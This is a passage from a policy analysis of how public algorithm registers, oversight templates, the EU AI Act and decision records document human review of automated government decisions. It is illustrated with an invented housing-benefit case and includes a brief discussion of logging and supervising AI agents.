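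That admission is more useful to a claimant than the assurance that an agent reviews the case, because it identifies what could go wrong and an adviser could cite it in an appeal. To judge how often it does go wrong, the adviser would also need to know how many matches agents reject and whether they read the claimant's own account first, but DWP's two statements don't cover either.

Records can also go out of date. In 2022 two English police forces, Hampshire and Thames Valley, published an entry for a tool that would help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse. They listed 46 risk factors and the sources of their data, and promised an impact assessment before deployment. Pi and colleagues found that by 2025 the forces had not added the assessment or updated their plans. The forces had put the tool on hold, but Pi and colleagues could establish this only from other sources. A woman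 who had reported abuse and read the entry in 2025 could reasonably have thought that officers would soon use the tool to assess her case.

British organisations decide for themselves whether a change is important enough to report and have no deadline for reporting it, while Chinese companies have ten working days to report a change.

Newer tools fit the six fields less well. KBY Technologies' *58% of the UK Government's New AI Tools Use Large Language Models*, an article by the company's news desk, reports that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, power 22 of the 38 tools in records first published in 2026. One summarises referrals for the Disclosure and Barring Service, which can bar people from working with children or vulnerable adults. A summary proposes no outcome, so the caseworker has nothing to override. It matters more whether the caseworker also reads the full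 referral, because the person who decides may otherwise never see a fact missing from the summary. Officials could record this under "provided information", but no field is dedicated to it.

### The Dutch and city registers

The Dutch national register is about nine times the size of the British one. By 5 June 2026, 513 organisations had joined and published 1,450 descriptions, up from 1,034 the previous July, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard*. Amsterdam had published 69. In the standard Dutch form, the section on responsible use has a heading for human intervention.

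*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) describes a template with more probing questions, which nine European cities developed through the Eurocities network. The template's oversight category covers how officials monitor the tool's performance, how people can intervene and how those affected can object. Officials must also classify the tool's use as descriptive, diagnostic, predictive or prescriptive.

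That classification would be helpful at Mrs Daly's council. If a program predicts an error in her claim, the caseworker still has to find the error and work out the award, whereas if it prescribes £38, the caseworker only has to agree or disagree. The British fields can hold the same information, but a reader has to extract it from a paragraph of prose.

However, the answers in the city template are also free text, and cities take part voluntarily. An official could complete the field on intervention by writing "staff can intervene at any time".

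Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first city registers in September 2020. Peljto and colleagues cite an analysis by Cath and Jansen, who found that the two cities had mostly listed uncontentious administrative uses and had left out sensitive areas such as welfare-fraud detection and predictive policing, where the human reviewer's role matters most to the people affected. Even good register fields don't help a claimant if the city never registered the tool that flagged the claim.

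### Canada's impact levels and the EU's database

Canada's federal government has departments describe the human role in their systems, and for some systems it also prescribes that role. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before it puts a system into use, and publishes the result. The answers place the system on one of four impact levels. At the two higher levels, a human must make the final decision.

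A Canadian who looks up a system's level can therefore work out the minimum human role without relying on the department's description of its staff. But the rule only determines who makes the final decision, so Green's objection to nominal reviewers applies here too. Another limitation is that officials who complete the questionnaire before launch can describe the review they plan but not how reviewers behave. Pi and colleagues note that Canada announced its first federal AI register in November 2025.

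The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems. Under Annex VIII of the Act, as adopted in 2024, a public authority that uses such a system must register its contact details, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of its fundamental-rights and data-protection impact assessments. The annex has no separate heading for what human reviewers do. Article 27 requires the authority to describe human oversight in its fundamental-rights assessment, so this information may reach the public through the summary, although a short summary could easily omit it.

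The public will not see some systems at all. Peljto and colleagues point out that authorities will register systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a closed section. The European Commission's guidelines also give logistic regression, a common statistical method for producing risk scores, as an example of a method that does not count as AI. If Mrs Daly's council were in the EU and had built its score that way, it might have nothing to register, although its caseworkers would be just as likely to defer to a score of 83. The British standard also covers simpler systems, and about a tenth of its entries are rule-based classifiers.

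### How complete the registers are, and who uses them

The British register held 161 records on 8 December 2026, by KBY's count. Public bodies had published 23 of them in 2024, 100 in 2025 and 38 in 2026. Only 13 came from councils, which make many of the decisions that affect people most directly, including those on housing benefit. *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an earlier count by the research group Tesseract, found 136 records from 73 public bodies. The Department for Work and Pensions and the science department had the most, with six each.

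These totals do not show how many tools are missing, because each department draws up its own list of tools that need a record. The government promised to publish, by the end of 2025, records for every tool that departments had identified by March of that year, and OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI* confirms that it did. The promise did not cover the public bodies attached to departments, or tools that a department had overlooked or introduced later.

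Missing departments are equally hard to identify. The search menu of the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency records* listed 37 organisations in June 2026, about half the number that Tesseract found. The culture department was not on the menu, yet KBY includes one of the department's tools among the year's additions. A department with no entries might also have no tools that meet the criteria.

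The gaps are easier to see in the Netherlands, because the dashboard gives each municipality's status. By June 2026, Gouda and Amstelveen had not joined, while Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined but published nothing. In *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025), the Dutch data-protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) had already called for registration to be compulsory for government organisations.

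Published entries also have gaps. Peljto and colleagues report that only 5% of the Dutch entries in a study by Esther Nieuwenhuizen included a fundamental-rights assessment. In an April 2026 entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, officials classed a program that checks satellite networks for radio interference as "impactful" but left the impact-assessment field empty. That omission probably harms nobody, but a blank in the entry for a benefit-fraud score would look the same. If officials had to explain each empty field, as the British rule requires for appeals, readers could tell harmless omissions from serious ones.

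Few studies have looked at who uses the registers. Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, reported that Dutch oversight authorities and civil-society watchdogs did not find them useful. The British government wrote its second tier for readers like these, and if they get little from an entry, an ordinary claimant is unlikely to get more. However, Pi and colleagues mention British civil-society groups that used records to investigate government tools.

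Nieuwenhuizen did find a benefit inside the organisations. Civil servants who had to complete an entry also had to consider whether the system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed the risks. She calls this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". This could be especially valuable for the fields about human involvement. A manager at Mrs Daly's council who had to describe what caseworkers check might ask them and learn that they seldom open the letters in a file. But the manager could also copy the official procedure into the form without asking anyone.

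Nobody outside the organisation checks the accuracy of British records, and an organisation faces no formal penalty for omissions, so an inaccurate or incomplete record could go unnoticed. Pi and colleagues note that in 2022 a House of Lords committee recommended regular reviews of entries and some form of penalty. In May 2025 the Government Digital Service planned to assess within a year whether the records were achieving their purpose.

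Making disclosure mandatory may not be enough to inform the public. Australian government bodies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decisions, reported that many of these statements were hard to find or contained little information.

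### Gaming, supplier secrecy and workload

Public bodies worry that people will use a record to evade checks. If DWP published which patterns its fraud models flag, some claimants could avoid them. The British guidance advises officials to manage this risk by limiting technical detail, and says they may still be able to explain how the tool fits into the overall decision.

This is a good answer for information about reviewers, because a fraudster gains almost nothing from knowing that caseworkers have had training or that they spend 20 minutes on each file. A few facts about human review are more sensitive, such as the fact that nobody reviews claims below a certain value, but officials could withhold those individually. The guidance recommends redacting some fields and briefly explaining why, rather than publishing no record.

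Critics think DWP takes secrecy much further than this. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* accuses the department of withholding details it used to disclose, and of treating even the programming languages it uses as too sensitive to publish. In Computer Weekly, one critic called the threat of welfare fraud DWP's "get-out-of-jail-free card to operate in secret". Both are campaigning statements, but knowing the name of a programming language seems unlikely to help anyone make a false claim.

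Suppliers may object that a record would expose their intellectual property. The government says the template asks only for general information, and suggests that officials go through the questions one by one with a reluctant supplier. If doubts remain, it advises them to check the contract and consult specialists. The objection is weak for most of the fields about human involvement. A company may own the formula behind Mrs Daly's score, but the council decides how its caseworkers check a claim and who hears an appeal. The objection is harder to dismiss for a description of what appears on the caseworker's screen, because the supplier may have designed the display.

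The remaining objection is the work involved. The government estimates that most teams need three to five hours to write a record if they already have the information. At that rate, all 161 records would have taken about 480 to 800 hours. But officials may first have to question suppliers, data scientists and operational staff, and then get approval from lawyers, press officers and senior managers. Keeping the record up to date takes more time.

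Publishing figures on human review would add little work where an organisation already collects them. The fictional admissions team counts its overrides and successful appeals every year, and could publish both numbers in one more sentence. Mrs Daly's council might have to start timing its reviews and checking samples of closed claims, which would take far more than five hours. But it would need those results to manage its caseworkers properly even without a register.

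## What formats have been proposed for documenting human oversight of a system?

A public register summarises a tool for outsiders, but the organisation that runs the tool and the auditors who check it need a fuller account of who oversees it, what those people look at and what they can do about a problem. Early documentation formats left out most of these details because they focused on the model. Two newer formats, from 2025 and 2026, cover them, but an organisation can complete either without reporting how many errors its overseers catch.

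### Model cards and factsheets

A model card, a format introduced in 2019, is a short document describing a trained model's intended use, performance and limitations. A factsheet covers a whole AI service, with the supplier describing its purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance for customers to examine. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that studies responsible uses of AI, notes that such templates often copy the electronics industry's safety data sheets or the nutrition labels on food. The templates range from one page to more than ten.

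A model card for the risk score at Mrs Daly's council might give error rates by age group and state that the developers intended the score for choosing which claims to review. An auditor could use that statement if the council started suspending payments to everyone who scored above 70. But the card would not identify who reviews a flagged claim, how much time they have, or whether they may ignore the flag.

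Partnership on AI also wanted teams to document feedback from people who are affected by a system but never use it, and recommended a University of Washington method called Diverse Voices for collecting it. Developers present their plans to a panel from an affected community, revise the design documents, and then ask the panel whether the revision represents its views accurately. A panel of pensioners, for example, might well point out that pension schemes sometimes pay arrears in a lump sum.

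### The oversight template of 2026

The template that Gaube and colleagues published in March 2026 starts with the people who oversee the system. Its 20 authors, from fields including computer science, psychology and law, developed it from a seminar in Germany the previous summer. They intend it for developers, auditors, regulators and researchers as well as organisations that use AI.

The form begins with the task layer, meaning the work that the AI system does or assists. It has four entries:

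- the task, with its goals, risks and measurable outcomes
- the AI system, including its inputs, outputs, degree of autonomy and known weaknesses
- the people who use it or whom it affects, with their skills, discretion, responsibilities and intentions
- the organisation, including reporting lines, rules and available resources

The oversight layer describes how people watch over that work. It also has four entries, for the oversight task, any technology that supports it, the personnel and the organisation. Four more entries cover how overseers monitor the system, assess risk, decide what to do and intervene.

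An organisation completes these eight entries separately for three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight involves looking for patterns across many cases and changing the system or the way people work with it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A complete form has 28 entries, including 24 on oversight, although organisations may leave out any that don't apply. The table shows how Mrs Daly's council might fill in those 24.

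| Entry | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight task | Correct a wrong award before it takes effect | Find mistakes that recur across claims | Check that reviews meet the law |
| Technology | Screen with the income mismatch and the documents on file | Dashboard of overrides and successful appeals | Audit log |
| Personnel | Caseworker, who may keep or change the award | Analyst and benefits manager, who may move the threshold | Compliance officer, who may suspend the score |
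| Organisation | Team leader sets the number of reviews per day | Monthly meeting with caseworkers | Reports to the audit committee |
| Monitor | Every flagged claim | Monthly figures and a sample of closed claims | Yearly audit, and after a serious complaint |
| Assess risk | Could a mistake cost this claimant money? | Do staff often misread one kind of income? | Do the reviews still count as meaningful? |
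| Decide | Guidance on when to telephone the claimant; note of reasons | Error rate that triggers a change; minutes | Legal criteria; written finding |
| Intervene | Correct the award or consult a colleague | Add a field for one-off payments | Order changes or stop the use of the score |

The entries describe roles, so one person can appear in several. Mrs Daly's caseworker both used the score and oversaw it in real time.

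People completing the form also describe how overseers report problems to one another. If Mrs Daly's council had tried to describe how the analyst is told about an error found on appeal, it might have found that it had no process for doing so.

Gaube and colleagues also set out what monitoring and intervention require. Overseers need to have the right information, notice the relevant part and interpret it correctly. To act on it, they need willingness, authority and skill, and a workable intervention has to exist. Mrs Daly's caseworker had the information and the authority but left the decisive letter unopened, so giving caseworkers more authority would not have helped Mrs Daly. The template has entries for signals and their interpretation but none for whether overseers notice the signals, so a council could fill in every box and miss this problem.

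### Trials in hiring, air traffic control and medicine

Gaube and colleagues applied the template to four uses of AI, and co-authors who knew each field completed the forms. In the hiring case, applicants record video answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the answers and rates each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100%. Poor sound leads to transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and those errors can lower the rating. A hiring manager gets a warning about poor transcripts and can disregard the rating. A technician monitors fairness measures across groups, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems are fairness issues.

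Writing down the roles and decision thresholds exposed a risk that two designated overseers would share responsibility and each might leave a problem to the other. Gaube and colleagues concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions. They do not say which two overseers they mean, and the completed form lists three kinds. The technician and the compliance officers seem the most likely pair, because either may stop the rating software and the form sets no threshold for doing so. Under the form, all the overseers are to rely on their training, duties and discretion.

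The hiring form contains another conflict, which is not discussed. The manager who is supposed to catch bad ratings is also responsible for filling the job quickly. The form lists time-to-hire as an outcome of the task and, separately, limited time as a risk to oversight. It has no entry for incentives, but a reader who compares the two layers can see that the manager has a reason to accept the ratings.

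In air traffic control, software predicts flight paths and possible collisions and suggests how to avoid them. Controllers can accept a suggestion, change it, override it or switch off the function. The form counts each of those choices as oversight and states that existing systems already log every action controllers take, including what they say to pilots. It also lists unclear responsibility between controllers and their supervisors as a risk. The same weakness appeared in two very different workplaces, although the co-authors may have been looking for it after discussing it at their seminar.

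In the insulin case, a pump automatically adjusts the doses of people with type 1 diabetes, even while they sleep. The main real-time overseer is the patient, who watches glucose trends, responds to alarms and can suspend the automation. Patients also have evidence that the pump lacks, since they can feel shaky or sweaty when a reading looks normal. Doctors review the longer-term data every quarter. The form leaves out compliance oversight, even though medical regulators approve the devices.

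The last case covers software that checks head scans for bleeding and signs of stroke. A radiologist makes the diagnosis and can ignore the software, while senior colleagues look for repeated errors. Radiologists document clinically significant disagreements with the software where local rules require it. When they agree with it, the form does not require an explanation, so an auditor would learn less about how they came to accept a wrong result.

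These trials show that the template suits very different systems and can prompt useful questions. They provide no evidence that it reduces harm, because Gaube and colleagues report no figures on errors, overrides or injuries before and after its use. The people who completed the forms also helped write the paper, so a busy benefits manager might find the entries harder to interpret or give vaguer answers. A better test would be to give the template to some council teams but not others and compare how many planted errors each group caught.

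### What AI Act Articles 13 and 14 ask for

The EU's AI Act has its own requirements for documenting the oversight of high-risk systems, and most of them fall on the supplier. Article 14 is mainly about design. The supplier must build the system so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
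- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

The supplier can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the customer to adopt. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The hiring case suggests this rule is risky because each checker may rely on the other.

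Article 13 requires the supplier to provide instructions for use. These must describe the Article 14 measures, including any technical features that help users interpret the output. They must also cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could create risks and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret its logs. In separate technical documentation, which regulators can inspect, the supplier must assess what human oversight the system needs. Like the duties in Article 26, these will not apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's annex until December 2027.

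A supplier can explain the override button but doesn't know whether a council gives its caseworkers five minutes or an hour for each claim. Under Article 26, the council must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires the council to describe the caseworkers' workload, so a complete set of instructions could still omit the facts that matter most to Mrs Daly.

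### TechOps and its human-oversight section

*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) offers three free templates for the technical documentation that the AI Act requires. They cover data, models and applications separately, so that each team documents what it is responsible for and refers to the other documents for the rest. The application template has a section on human oversight, alongside others on deployment, risk, testing and monitoring.

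That section follows Articles 13 and 14. It covers the points at which a person makes or checks a decision, how to override the system in an emergency, user training, safety guidelines and the system's limitations. These correspond fairly well to the duties on understanding, interpretation and intervention. The description of the section does not mention automation bias, which Article 14 names.

TechOps treats each version of a document as fixed. If Mrs Daly's council lowered its threshold from 70 to 60, an auditor could compare the versions to see when it did so and whether it had updated the oversight section to allow for the extra reviews. Teams can keep the files in a version-control system, which also records who changed them.

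Lucaj and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners, most of them researchers and developers. Thirteen didn't know what documentation the Act requires. Many worried that the templates would overwhelm someone responsible for only one task, and some stressed that the paperwork had to fit into their normal workflow. Lucaj and colleagues concluded that developers would mainly record what their tools could log automatically as they wrote code. Tools could log a model's accuracy this way, but they couldn't determine from the code whether a caseworker feels able to contradict a manager. No participant's listed job was to review a system's outputs, so the interviews provide little evidence about whether the oversight section includes the right questions.

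The example application monitors construction sites through cameras and sensors and raises an alert if, for instance, someone enters a danger zone. The documentation records that people validate the alerts. Like the trials of the oversight template, the example shows that a team can describe such a check, but does not measure how well the check works.

### How the formats compare

Lucaj and colleagues also reviewed other templates for the AI Act. Use Case Cards describe a system's purpose and stakeholders, and AI Cards summarise its technical features and risk management. The European Commission's 2025 template for general-purpose models focuses on training data sources. Lucaj and colleagues found that existing formats lacked the detail the law requires on human oversight, although they were comparing those formats with their own.

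Practitioners said that the lack of technical standards was a serious problem. Under the Act, a supplier that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Using TechOps or the oversight template doesn't create this presumption, so a supplier would have good reason to prefer a standard even if its questions about reviewers were weaker.

The table compares the main formats with the questions that the Dutch data-protection authority wrote for organisations designing a review.

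| Format | Authority | Competence | Time | Incentives | Results | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards and factsheets | No | No | No | No | The model's performance | Developers and customers |
| Oversight template (2026) | Yes, for users and each kind of overseer | Yes | Only as a resource constraint | Only through people's "intentions" | Outcomes of oversight, but no compulsory figures | Organisations using AI, developers, auditors, regulators |
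| TechOps application template (2025) | Means of overriding the system | User training | None described | None described | System performance and incidents | Developers, compliance staff, auditors |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Ability to override or stop the system | Information needed to interpret it | No | Only awareness of automation bias | The system's accuracy | Organisations using the system; regulators |
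| Dutch regulator's questions (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes, through timing and workload | What the organisation expects of reviewers | Testing and monitoring | People who design or carry out reviews |

None of the formats in the table addresses the affected person. The Dutch questions come closest to covering the conditions in which reviewers work, and a council could use them to write better answers in the oversight template. For example, it could state under "personnel" whether caseworkers have to write a justification when they override the score but not when they accept it.

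### Agents and decisions too fast to review one by one

All these formats are easiest to complete when a person can look at each output. An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions, such as requesting documents and updating records, to reach a goal, and it often chooses the steps itself. Suppose Mrs Daly's council gave an agent 1,000 claims to review overnight and it took 20 steps on each. A person would need about 167 hours to check all 20,000 steps at 30 seconds each. If each step independently had a 1% chance of error, about 18% of the claims would contain at least one mistake.

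The council could instead require a caseworker to approve every proposed cut. Checking 60 cuts at 20 minutes each would take 20 hours. But the caseworker might see only the conclusion that Mrs Daly's pension was £600 a month, and not the much earlier step where the agent misread the payment. Nobody would look at claims where the agent wrongly left an award too low, unless the council also checked a sample of those.

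Gaube and colleagues focus on real-time oversight but accept that it may be infeasible for systems in which several AI programs interact. Such systems may also need guardrails set by people before deployment. For the council's agent, the form would have to record which actions it may take alone, which need approval, who set those limits and who can stop it. For example, the agent might be able to ask a pension scheme for a letter but not to reduce an award. The insulin form already works somewhat like this, because patients set targets and respond to alarms without approving every small dose change.

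Monitoring also has to keep pace with the speed of the system. In a January 2026 report, the ICO warned that agents operate with limited human involvement by design, so harm may continue for longer before anyone notices. A monthly check might suit a team of caseworkers, but an agent that processes a month's claims in one night could repeat the same mistake on all of them before the first check.

The ICO's call for evidence on agents ran from 8 October to 20 November 2026. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the 37-page document sets out how the regulator reads existing law but creates no binding rules. The ICO will use the responses in its guidance and its planned statutory code. It did not suggest that organisations could wait for the code. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes the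 ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying on the day the call opened that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance."

The call contains 30 requests for evidence, by the count in Rijo's *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (2026). Several concern documentation. The ICO wants to know how organisations:

- record an agent's identity alongside its actions in logs that reveal tampering
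- provide summaries and audit trails showing what an agent did and with whose data
- use logs to keep decisions with several stages within the law

It also asks what developers should tell the organisations that use their agents, so that everyone knows who is legally responsible for the personal data. This information could keep a gap like the one in the hiring case from arising between companies.

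Good answers would make an agent's actions much easier to trace, but would not necessarily reveal much about the people overseeing it. A tamper-evident log could prove that the agent opened the pension scheme's letter at 2.14 a.m. and that a caseworker clicked "approve" at 9.03, even if the caseworker had read nothing. The ICO recognises that policy alone can't solve many of the problems with agents, and that organisations also need governance and technical measures. Its guidance on AI and automated decisions was still forthcoming on 13 November, according to its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

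### When the form and the work diverge

One objection to all these formats is that they describe the oversight an organisation intends. The employer in the ICO's case study could have truthfully described its training in any of them without revealing the rubber-stamped rejections. Gaube and colleagues themselves warn that oversight can become symbolic and create an illusion of control, and that productivity targets may reward people for accepting outputs quickly.

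Green objects that nominal reviewers legitimise flawed software, and a form with 28 completed entries about those reviewers could make the problem worse. Regulators would be wrong to treat such a form as evidence that the oversight works.

The form does have value, because someone can test what it states. An auditor can't check a council's statement that caseworkers "exercise appropriate oversight", but can use computer records to check a statement that they open every document on a flagged claim and have 30 minutes to do so. If the records show that the typical review takes 11 minutes and that half the letters stay unopened, the council will have to change either the workload or the form. Even a description of intentions can reveal a poor plan, as in the hiring case, where the conflict was visible before anyone had reviewed an applicant.

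Descriptions that were accurate at launch may become inaccurate. Gaube and colleagues point out that people who rely on AI get less practice and can lose the expertise they need to oversee it. A caseworker who could work out any award by hand in 2026 may be slower and less confident by 2029, while the entry on competence still lists the same training course. Fixed, dated versions make an old entry easy to spot, but someone has to retest the caseworkers to find out whether it is still true.

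Who fills in the form also matters. Gaube and colleagues found that detailed answers needed both people who work directly with the system and experts in technology and governance. Mrs Daly's caseworkers would know that they rarely have time for the letters, but they may be reluctant to say so in a document that their manager will sign. The council should therefore also enter the share of planted errors they catch, which it can measure without relying on what they report.

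## What should the record and the notice of a single decision say?

An oversight template describes how an organisation intends people to oversee a system, but only a decision record can show what a caseworker did in a particular case. The ICO's draft guidance asks for such a record without listing its contents. A good record would let an appeal officer reconstruct what the reviewer saw, read and concluded, and what else the reviewer could have done. The notice can be much shorter, but it must contain the facts that the affected person is best placed to correct, which in Mrs Daly's case means the £600.

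### A framework borrowed from judicial review

Cobbe and colleagues modelled their framework, reviewability, on how English judges review the decisions of public officials. A court generally asks whether an official reached a decision properly, not whether the result was right. Officials must consider all the relevant information, ignore anything irrelevant and rely on accurate facts. They may take advice, but they can't hand the whole decision to someone else.

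A judge can check most of this without understanding how a model works. To find out whether Mrs Daly's caseworker considered the relevant information, the judge would need a list of the documents the caseworker opened, not the formula behind the score. Cobbe and colleagues think companies should keep similar records, but don't argue that companies should meet the legal standards for public bodies.

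They divide the life of a system into four stages and suggest records for each.

| Stage | What to record | Example from Mrs Daly's council |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Aims of the system, the process it replaces, impact assessments, contracts with suppliers | Minutes of the meeting that decided whether underpayments mattered |
| Model building | Sources of the data, how developers prepared it, methods they tried and dropped, test results | A note that the labels came from earlier caseworkers' findings |
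| Decision-making | Staff training, inputs and outputs, versions and times, manual data entry, what users saw, what happened after the decision | The clerk's entry of £600 as monthly income |
| Investigation | Reasons for each audit, its findings and any changes; what the organisation disclosed, to whom and why | The appeal officer's finding that the £600 was a one-off payment |

The record of a single decision only needs to cover what differs from case to case. For everything else, it can list the versions of the model and procedure in use that day, so that an investigator can look them up.

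Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually occurs, because daily practice often departs from the written procedure. If the council's form had a box marked "all evidence considered", Mrs Daly's caseworker would probably have ticked it, since the procedure requires caseworkers to consider all the evidence. The document storage system could instead list the documents the caseworker opened, which would contradict the tick.

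Incomplete records can also mislead investigators. If the council had kept only the score and the new award, an investigator might have spent weeks testing the model, when the causes were a clerk's entry and an unopened letter. Recording everything would also be a mistake. Cobbe and colleagues want information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use it. A video of the caseworker's screen would be accurate, but few appeal officers would have time to watch it. Under their framework, each organisation chooses its own fields, and Cobbe and colleagues report no trial of the framework.

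### What the AI Act requires in a log

The AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. It specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. If Mrs Daly lived in the EU, Article 12 would not require the log of her risk score to identify her caseworker.

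Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Legal disputes can take years, as the Uber drivers' case did, so a council should keep its records at least until the deadlines for appeals and court claims have passed.

Organisations also have little technical guidance on what to log. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* reports that no standard for Article 12 is final, although two drafts exist. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a design for software that checks compliance with the Act, requires six fields: the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. It also checks that each log entry links to the system's version. The list is sensible but stricter than the wording of Article 12.

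Recording who the operator was can be difficult. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed a logging system and could then trace what its AI had done, but the logs identified only the customer organisation, not the individual reviewer. To fix this, the company would have had to change how people log in, which might have conflicted with their privacy.

A complete technical log may show little about human oversight. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that keeping a log and ensuring human oversight are separate duties under the Act. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log can satisfy part of the recording duty without showing that effective oversight was possible.

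*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes extra fields to fill this gap, including the system's intended role, its actual role, the points at which people checked it, and who owned the final decision. At Mrs Daly's council, the score was only supposed to select claims for review, but it has more influence than that if caseworkers regularly cut awards after opening one document. The paper's examples are an invented hiring process and a published dispute with Air Canada, so it is uncertain how well busy staff could keep such a log.

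### Privacy International's proposal for workers

The AI Act's logs mainly serve organisations and regulators. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* (March 2026) concerns workers managed by algorithms. The campaign group wrote its recommendations for gig-economy platforms but thinks they would suit any employer that uses algorithms to manage workers.

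Privacy International wants companies to attach a label such as "fully-automated", "algorithm-supported" or "no algorithmic involvement" to every management decision. If a person took part, the company would have to state who did what, when, and what information they used. It would also have to identify the algorithm, link to its entry in a public register and explain how to ask for a human review. The reasons would have to be specific. A courier should learn how many deliveries the company expected on a certain date and how many the courier made, not just that the deliveries were "slower than expected".

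In one of the group's scenarios, a platform deactivates a courier's account after several customers report the courier and a member of staff acts on the reports. The notice gives the number of reports, their dates and times, and the general reason for them. If the courier has a risk score, the notice includes it and the percentage of workers in the same risk category. It also states which teams reviewed the case, how long each took, how one team escalates a case to another, and the job titles and relative seniority of the people involved. The courier must have an easy way to contest the decision and add information.

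Knowing how long the review took and how senior the reviewer was would help the courier decide what to challenge. If a junior agent dealt with nine customer reports in 50 seconds, or less than six seconds each, the courier could reasonably argue that nobody had reviewed them. If a senior investigator had spent two hours on the same reports, the courier would probably do better to dispute what the customers said.

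The percentage is also useful because a "high risk" label is weak evidence about one courier if 40% of the couriers in the city have it. But statistics can't replace reasons. The group gives an example of poor practice in which a driver gets a text message saying that he is above the local fraud threshold and what percentage of workers are in his category. A driver who received only that would not know which trips to dispute.

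A weakness of the labels is that the company chooses them. A platform with token reviewers could call its decisions "algorithm-supported", and readers would have to find the problem from the other details. People can also dispute what counts as "no algorithmic involvement". Many French courts have held that a score used only to select people for checks is not part of the later decision, and Mrs Daly's council could use the same reasoning to leave its score out. A notice should therefore state what the program did as well as giving a label.

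### A decision record for Mrs Daly's claim

An experiment on responsibility suggests that a record should also include the choices the reviewer had. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone in ten emergencies. Depending on the group, an AI system let them choose from six, four, two or one of the possible actions. Every action in the last emergency led to a crash. People with a single option felt less responsible than the others, but it made no significant difference whether the others had two, four or six. Everyone could also reject all the actions, but people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues think they rarely did so probably because doing nothing could not resolve the emergency. A record should therefore not count an option as a real choice just because it appeared on the screen.

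The table below shows how the council might have recorded the review that cut Mrs Daly's award, with a final entry from her appeal. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry | Source or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the program | Algorithm-supported. The program selected the claim but proposed no award | The label comes from Privacy International; the explanation stops it from hiding what the program did |
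| Score and version | 83, threshold 70, model version 3.2 | *ComplianceAtlas* asks for the output and a link to the version |
| Data behind the score | Pension of £600 a month, entered by a clerk on 27 August; claimant declared £160 | Cobbe and colleagues suggest recording manual data entry |
| Decision maker | Housing-benefit caseworker, staff code 417, may change awards without approval | Privacy International asks for job title and seniority; the code protects the caseworker's privacy |
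| Options | Keep or change the award, request evidence, telephone the claimant, refer to team leader | Faas and colleagues found that people without a choice felt less responsible |
| Provisional view | 10.06, before seeing the score: "Pension £160 a month. £104 looks right." | Shows whether the caseworker's view changed after seeing the score |
| What the caseworker then saw | 10.06: score of 83 and the warning "income mismatch" | Cobbe and colleagues suggest recording what users see |
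| Evidence | Opened: claim form, August bank statement. Not opened: pension scheme's letter of 18 August. Claimant not contacted | Lets an appeal officer check whether the caseworker considered the relevant information |
| Time and workload | 14 September 2026, 10.02 to 10.13; 40 reviews assigned that day | Privacy International asks for the length of the review; the workload helps explain it |
| Outcome and reasons | Award cut from £104 to £38. "Bank statement confirms £600 a month." Written at 10.12, submitted at 10.13 | An appeal officer needs the reasons, and the times show that they came before the decision |
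| Escalation | None | Privacy International asks for an explanation of any escalation |
| Later events | 9 November: award restored to £104 on appeal. The £600 was a one-off payment. Analyst informed: no | Cobbe and colleagues suggest recording the consequences of a decision |

An appeal officer reading this record could notice the unopened letter and find the probable mistake within a minute. The software could also use the same information to warn the caseworker about unread documents when they try to submit a decision.

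Recording a provisional view takes a little extra time, but it lets the council compare caseworkers' judgments before and after they see the score, as in the Catalan experiment. The override rate doesn't allow that comparison. Suppose caseworkers first wrote that the award looked right in 100 reviews, then cut 30 of those awards after seeing the score. The council could audit those 30 files to find out whether the score had drawn attention to real errors or led caseworkers to cut correct awards.

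Caseworkers may still be suspicious from the start, because they know that the claims in their queue have high scores. The council could mix in some randomly chosen claims, as DWP does with its checks on advances. Caseworkers might also type "looks right" every time to reveal the score sooner, but an experienced officer reading a sample of the entries would probably notice.

### The notice to Mrs Daly

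The council can write a much shorter notice from the same record. This letter is also an illustration.

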